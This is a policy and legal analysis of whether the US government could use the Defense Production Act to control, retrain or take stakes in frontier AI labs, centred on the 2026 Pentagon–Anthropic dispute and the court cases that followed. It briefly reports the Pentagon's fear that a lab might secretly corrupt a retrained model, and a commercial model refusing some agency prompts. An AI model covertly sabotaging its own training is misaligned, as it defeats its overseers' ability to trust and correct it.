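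Some supporters say that rising costs make a single project inevitable, so the only choice is whether to design it well. Forethought answers that two projects can survive if AGI brings in more than twice what it costs to train. If training costs $100 billion and the market is worth $250 billion, two equal competitors would each earn $125 billion and cover their costs. Sharing a single project among governments would not necessarily solve the problem of power. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) points out that a successful global project could become powerful compared with any of the states that created it.

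### Whether the labs would cooperate

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) doubts that nationalization will happen. Buying the companies at market price would cost trillions of dollars, and seizing them would bring lawsuits and political opposition. The government has also had little experience with large nationalizations in recent decades. Technology companies make up about a third of the S&P 500's value, so a takeover that wiped out their expected profits from AI could damage the whole market.

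Belfield thinks the Act would probably be the government's main legal authority, but he describes it as a way to have government orders completed first rather than as a more intrusive power. He therefore expects the government to want willing partners, and proposes a public-private partnership between the United States, its allies and the leading companies, modeled on the program that built the F-35 fighter. His description of the Act fits how agencies normally use it but leaves out the allocation power.

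He ranks private, national and allied projects on seven properties. The national project comes first only on security, and last on being peaceful, non-adversarial and hard to misuse. The allied project comes first on five of the seven but last on feasibility. These rankings are his own judgments, and the multinational F-35 program is notorious for delays and cost overruns. But an allied partnership would have a clear advantage over the Act, because it could bring in, by agreement, foreign suppliers that American ratings cannot reach, such as TSMC and ASML, the Dutch company that makes essential chipmaking equipment.

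Any secure project would also have trouble recruiting. Belfield writes that keeping out state spies would require intrusive background checks, limits on foreign travel and personal devices, and work in cramped, windowless rooms. He expects these measures to slow research and drive people away. Hendrycks and colleagues add that a large fraction of the top researchers such a project would need are Chinese nationals, whom strict clearance rules would be most likely to exclude.

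*Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?* (2026), an essay by jhallard, who spent several years on the technical side of a frontier lab, argues that the difficulty goes beyond recruitment. Much of what keeps a lab at the frontier is tacit knowledge, which people learn by working together and never write down. The government can seize chips or code, but not this knowledge. California's lack of non-compete agreements also lets researchers move to a rival whenever they like, and many of the most important ones are already rich enough to quit. Meta hired leading researchers from OpenAI and DeepMind on enormous pay packages but had still not caught up when jhallard wrote.

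The essay's scenario, which jhallard acknowledges is invented, begins with the government forcing Anthropic to retrain a model. The work takes twice as long as usual, three or four important researchers leave, and their teams have to reorganize. Investors then become nervous, and the government has to guarantee the company's debts in return for seats on its board. By the end, the government controls a lab no longer at the frontier. Meta's experience is decent evidence that money alone cannot assemble a leading team, but weaker evidence of how an existing team would respond to an order.

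A compelled contract would work much better for computing time than for research. Suppose the Pentagon requires a lab to accept two contracts, one for a million hours on its chips and one for a new method that halves the cost of training a frontier model. An inspector can count the hours, but nobody can specify the new method in advance. The lab could object that it does not sell this kind of research. If the Commerce Department overruled it, the lab could assign its weaker researchers and still appear to comply. The Act punishes willful refusal, which in research is very hard to distinguish from ordinary failure.

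Researchers might join a government project willingly. Many scientists joined the Manhattan Project because they feared a German atomic bomb, and a comparable scare could motivate AI researchers. The Act would be more useful in that case, since priority for scarce equipment would help attract them. In its charter, OpenAI promises that if a safety-conscious project comes close to AGI first, it will stop competing with that project and help it. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) reports that labs worry about antitrust scrutiny if they work together. A voluntary agreement under the Act could largely solve that problem.

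The need for willing researchers may also shrink because, as jhallard acknowledges, every frontier lab is trying to automate its own research. A lab that depends on 200 irreplaceable people is easy to break, but one with 15 executives in charge of automated research would be more like a defense contractor, which the government knows how to manage. The government might gain control simply by waiting. Automation would also make the Act more powerful, because the government could obtain research by ordering computing time and access to the models that do it.

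### Who should own the labs

In 2026 the argument moved from control to ownership. Senator Bernie Sanders proposed that the government take a 50% stake in the large AI companies, and news reports described preliminary talks between Trump administration officials and companies including OpenAI and Anthropic about government stakes or profit-sharing.

Adam Thierer opposes all of this in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He calls outright government ownership "hard" nationalization and equity stakes or profit-sharing "soft" nationalization, using the second term more narrowly than Cheng and Katzke do. He mainly argues that societies discover which ideas work through competition. If the government owned part of the industry, officials would have to choose which companies and technical approaches deserved support. He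 thinks broad taxes and general regulation could deal with AI's risks and the distribution of its profits.

His argument is strongest against government shareholdings in ordinary commercial AI. It is weaker against Aschenbrenner, who thinks superintelligence is a weapon and would not want market competition to determine who gets it. People who want AI development to slow down would see some of the lost innovation as a benefit.

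In *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, the national security journalist Ackerman (2026) argues from the left for public ownership. He objects that a few very rich men control a technology that some of their own employees think could kill everyone, and he cites an Anthropic researcher who puts the chance of that above 10% within a decade. He considers ownership a question of who is sovereign, wants the owners to receive no compensation, and writes that the Act "can be the lever of victory".

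The concern about unaccountable owners is serious, and it doesn't depend on the Act. Forethought's worry about concentrated power applies to private companies too, though Hadshar and Davidson would rather have several companies than one state monopoly. Ackerman would have to explain how public ownership would keep a president from using the labs for his own purposes.

The Act is a poor tool for Ackerman's goal because it no longer lets the government take property. Even if it did, the Fifth Amendment would require the government to pay just compensation. At most, the threat of burdensome orders might push owners to negotiate, but they would expect to be paid. The Pentagon would also be an obvious beneficiary of any orders under the Act, which is awkward for Ackerman because he complains that the AI industry is embedding itself in the security state.

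A new law could solve most of the legal problem Ackerman raises, though Congress could not remove the government's duty to pay. The law would not answer Thierer, who objects to government ownership however it comes about, or make China less afraid of an American project. Researchers could also still resign, even if Congress gave the government every share in a frontier lab.

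## The Pentagon's threat to Anthropic and the fight over the Act, 2026

In February 2026, the defense secretary threatened to use the Act against Anthropic in a dispute over two contract clauses. Writers who debated a government AGI project had mostly imagined Washington using the Act in a race with China.

American defense and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Anthropic's terms for military users allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In fall 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and allow "all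 lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two prohibitions. It argued that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance AI makes possible, and that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably.

On January 9, 2026, Hegseth made the demand general policy with a memorandum requiring "any lawful use" language in all of the department's AI contracts. On February 24 he met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", but gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. If it refused, he would designate Anthropic a supply chain risk and cut it off from the military and its partners, or might instead use the Act to make the company supply Claude without the restrictions.

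Amodei publicly refused on February 26. The next afternoon, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply chain designation and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company. Both men allowed a phase-out of up to six months, and Trump threatened civil and criminal consequences if Anthropic was unhelpful during it. Neither mentioned the Act, although Title I would have been the obvious authority for making Anthropic keep serving the government during the phase-out.

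Endrias and Rozenshtein (2026), in *Pentagon’s Anthropic Designation Won’t Survive First Contact with Legal System*, point out that Hegseth's two threats had opposite premises. An order under the Act would have treated Claude as essential, while the designation treated it as too dangerous to use. They describe his approach as close to the beginning of "a partial nationalization of the AI industry", in which the government seizes a technology or else destroys the company that withholds it. This overstates what the government gained, since it got no shares, no model weights and no say in how Anthropic ran its business. But the ban on commercial activity could have ruined the company, because Amazon and Google, which provide its cloud computing, are major Pentagon contractors.

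### What the Pentagon could demand

The day after the ultimatum, Rozenshtein argued that the legal answer depends on what the government asks for. The easiest case is priority access to the same version of Claude that everyone else buys. This is an ordinary use of the priority power, so Anthropic could have disputed little except the delivery date. But an order on Anthropic's regular terms would have come with the same two restrictions.

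Hegseth wanted Claude without its usage restrictions, and both sides have a real argument about that demand. The government could say that it wanted the same product, with the same weights and abilities, on different terms, and could rely on the allocation power's broad phrase "upon such conditions". Anthropic could answer that its usage policy is part of the service it sells, and that it offers nobody an unrestricted Claude. The Commerce Department's rules on refusing orders would help the company, but the department could override them.

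Anthropic would then have to argue that the Act itself does not let the government force a company to supply something new. The Federal Emergency Management Agency and the Department of Homeland Security hold that it does. James Baker, the former judge whom Rozenshtein quotes on the allocation power, disagrees. If Congress had meant this, he writes, "it ought to be clearly stated in the law".

The major questions doctrine supports Baker. Under it, courts expect clear authorization from Congress before they let the executive claim a power of vast economic or political importance. In February 2026 the Supreme Court held that a statute letting the president "regulate" imports did not let him impose tariffs. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that the doctrine has no exception for national security statutes, and he counted the lack of historical precedent against the government. Only two other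 justices joined him on this. Anthropic could likewise argue that the allocation power has rarely been used. The government would reply that the Act, unlike the statute in the tariff case, plainly exists to direct private companies.

Rozenshtein thinks the breadth of the allocation clause arguably favors the government, though he agrees with Bullock that neither side is certain to win. Facts that emerged in the later litigation strengthen the government's case. The two restrictions existed only in the contract, and Anthropic could not enforce them technically or see how the Pentagon used the model. Removing them would not have changed the software, so a court might find it hard to call the result a new product.

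New contract terms would not help if Claude itself refused a task. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the ordinary commercial version, which refused some of the agency's prompts. If the military version refused to help choose targets, for example, the government would have to demand a retrained model.

The government could base that demand on the Act's definition of "services", which includes developing a critical technology item. Anthropic would have a much stronger argument against it than on the contract terms, because its engineers cannot update Claude like ordinary software. They must train a new model to replace the old one, which looks very much like making a new product.

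The nearest precedents are the FBI's attempts in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software that would unlock iPhones. In one case, a magistrate judge in New York refused the government's request because it wanted "authority that Congress chose not to confer". The government would have a firmer legal basis under the Defense Production Act, because the FBI relied on the All Writs Act, a procedural law that fills gaps in other statutes. Still, the Apple cases suggest judges are reluctant to make a company build something that undermines its own product.

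Anthropic could also argue that training a model involves editorial choices, and that the First Amendment stops the government from forcing the company to express values it rejects. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court recognized some algorithmic curation as protected expression, but several justices questioned how far this principle extends. It is unclear whether it covers model training.

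Forced retraining also has a practical problem. The Pentagon later told the court that it feared Anthropic might secretly corrupt an updated model. An official who believed this would have little reason to force the company to retrain Claude.

### Weights and mergers

Rozenshtein goes no further than retraining, but his reasoning also applies to larger demands that a government AGI project might make. For example, the government could order Anthropic to hand over Claude's weights, with the right to copy and modify them. Most labs could answer such an order by saying that they have never supplied such a thing. Anthropic's position is weaker because it already delivers models to the Pentagon or its contractors and cannot access, alter or shut them down once they are installed. The government could therefore present its order as a change to the license. It could then retrain the model itself,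 which would avoid much of the First Amendment problem.

However, an order for unlimited rights to the weights would give the government most of what makes the product valuable. It would look a lot like a use of the Act's lapsed requisition power, and Anthropic would have a strong claim for compensation. A court would probably be more skeptical of it than of an order that only removed the two restrictions.

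An order to merge two labs would be even harder to defend, because Title I has no provision on who owns or manages a company. The government could try to make both labs work for the same project, but it would need their consent or a new law to merge them.

### How the threat worked as leverage

Hegseth's threat could be useful even if the government would have lost in court. Baker writes that a potential legal power can be "sufficient leverage to achieve a result through consultation". Because willful refusal is a crime for which executives could go to prison, Bullock expects that a lab would comply under protest and immediately ask a court for a temporary restraining order, which judges can sometimes grant within days. The government would get what it wanted until a judge granted the order, and officials who had stretched the statute would risk only losing in court.

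However, a court ruling against one doubtful order would make it harder to threaten the next company. Officials therefore have some reason to avoid testing the power in court, which may partly explain why the Pentagon didn't carry out its threat.

There is little evidence that such threats work on AI labs. Anthropic refused. Other leading labs had reportedly accepted the Pentagon's terms for unclassified work, and Elon Musk's xAI had reportedly accepted them for classified work, but these agreements seem to predate the ultimatum. The day after the designation, OpenAI announced a classified contract that it said ruled out mass domestic surveillance, autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions. Endrias and Rozenshtein caution that OpenAI's published terms may amount to little more than "all lawful use", because they depend on laws and policies that the government can change.

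The administration continued to use the Act for energy. In April 2026 Trump invoked Title III to expand natural gas capacity, and in October he used the Act to increase fuel production, as described in CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act*.

### The court cases

The Pentagon had relied on two procurement statutes, so Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9. In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked the government's measures on March 26 and ruled for the company on most of its claims on August 27. She found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, denied it due process and exceeded its authority under the statute at issue, which concerns sabotage by an "adversary".

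Hegseth's threat to use the Act hurt the government in this case. Lin reasoned that invoking it would have meant Anthropic was essential to national security, which was hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage. She also cited an email from March 4, the day after Hegseth signed the formal designation, in which Under Secretary Emil Michael told Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal. Anthropic lost one claim, based on *Youngstown*, the steel seizure case. Lin held that the company had not shown that Trump clearly lacked constitutional authority for his directive to the agencies.

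The other case went better for the Pentagon. On September 25, a panel of the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld a designation under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that Hegseth had not exceeded his authority under that statute or the Constitution, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree to a rehearing because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018.

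The Pentagon's best argument is about reliability. Writing for the America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty the military faces when an essential supplier reserves control over lawful uses of its technology. That uncertainty is a good reason to choose another supplier, which Lin's ruling allows, but a much weaker reason to forbid every military contractor to do business with Anthropic.

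Neither case decided what Title I permits, but both would matter if a lab challenged an order under the Act. Lin's ruling suggests that the government could not use an order to punish a lab for its opinions, though it did not decide whether training a model is itself speech. The D.C. Circuit would probably be more sympathetic to the government. When it refused to suspend the designation in April, it weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage how the Pentagon obtains "vital AI technology" during a war. That reasoning applies even more strongly to an order to supply AI than to a decision to exclude a supplier.

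Meanwhile, agencies got some of what they wanted by agreement. In April Anthropic briefed officials on its new Mythos model and gave government partners access to it. News reports indicated the National Security Agency and NASA had begun deploying it.

### Government stakes in companies

The administration has bought shares in companies in other industries, and at least one purchase relied on the Act. In July 2025 MP Materials, an American company that mines rare earths, announced that the Pentagon would buy $400 million of its preferred stock and was in position to become its largest shareholder. The Congressional Research Service reports that the company's securities filings cite section 303, the part of Title III that covers purchases and subsidies. Section 303 does not explicitly authorize buying shares, so the government has to read its power to "make provision" for financial incentives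 as including share purchases.

On the same reading, the government could buy a stake in any frontier lab willing to sell one, but it would need far more money. A 15% stake in a lab worth $500 billion would cost $75 billion, about two and a half times what the Pentagon requested for all its uses of the Act in fiscal 2027.

Congress has considered limits on these purchases. H.R. 7688, the DPA Modernization Act of 2026, would forbid using the DPA for a purchase that left the government with 15% or more of a company's equity. It would also allow a purchase only if the company could not raise more equity privately on commercially reasonable terms. The government would have to sell its stake as soon as commercially feasible. A leading lab with plenty of willing investors could not meet the financing test, so the bill would mostly rule out stakes in successful labs while allowing the government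 to rescue a struggling one.

A Senate defense panel has proposed its own guardrails on Pentagon equity investments, along with an oversight board and required briefings (Williams, 2026, *NDAA provisions would reshape Pentagon’s use of ownership stakes in private companies*).

### Renewing the Act

The House Financial Services Committee approved H.R. 7688 by 41 votes to 0 on April 15, 2026. The bill would extend the Act to September 30, 2031. By mid-August no senator had introduced a companion bill.

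Its most important change for AI would let the president use Title I only to address a national emergency he had declared, a declared natural disaster or a public health emergency. Under this rule, Hegseth could not have sent Anthropic an order based on a contract dispute alone.

But the president decides when to declare a national emergency, which weakens the limit. Trump could have declared one on the afternoon of the deadline. The Pentagon also uses rated orders constantly, so presidents would have a strong reason to keep a suitable emergency in force at all times, and government lawyers might stretch it to cover a frontier lab. The bill's reporting rules might do more to restrain a president. Agencies would have to list all their actions under Titles I and III in annual reports to Congress, which would make it harder to quietly divert a large share of the country's compute.

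The bill would let the government exceed the $50 million limit on purchases without an act of Congress, requiring only written notice above $100 million. This would make Dodge's plan for a government cloud easier to carry out, if Congress provided the money. The bill would also create a subcommittee on emerging technology, including AI, within the interagency committee that oversees the Act.

In *The Defense Production Act*, a critique for the libertarian Cato Institute, Grabow (2026) objects that the Act has become a "general-purpose tool of presidential economic intervention", which presidents of both parties use to subsidize favored industries. The emergency requirement would do little to limit those subsidies, because they come from Title III.

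Congress has also considered changing the law that Hegseth used instead of the Act. A defense bill pending in July 2026 would prohibit the government from designating a domestic company as a supply chain risk for refusing contract terms, according to *Dispatch from Anthropic v. Department of War Summary Judgment* (2026). If Congress passed this prohibition but renewed Title I unchanged, a future defense secretary in a similar dispute would have more reason to use the Act.

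Most of the Act's powers were due to expire on September 30, 2026. Congress appears to have extended them, since the administration announced its fuel program under the Act in October. A stopgap measure extends another expiring law, on sharing cyber threat information, until December 11, and the Act probably has the same deadline. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*, reports that banks, utilities and other industries want a longer extension of the cyber law in the annual defense bill. Congress could use that bill to renew the Act too.

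Congress has reauthorized parts of the Act at least 53 times since 1950, so a long lapse is unlikely. But the Act's authority lapsed from October 1990 to August 1991, and again in October and November 2025. The second lapse ended about three months before Hegseth met Amodei. If it had continued into February, Hegseth could not have threatened Anthropic with a Title I order.
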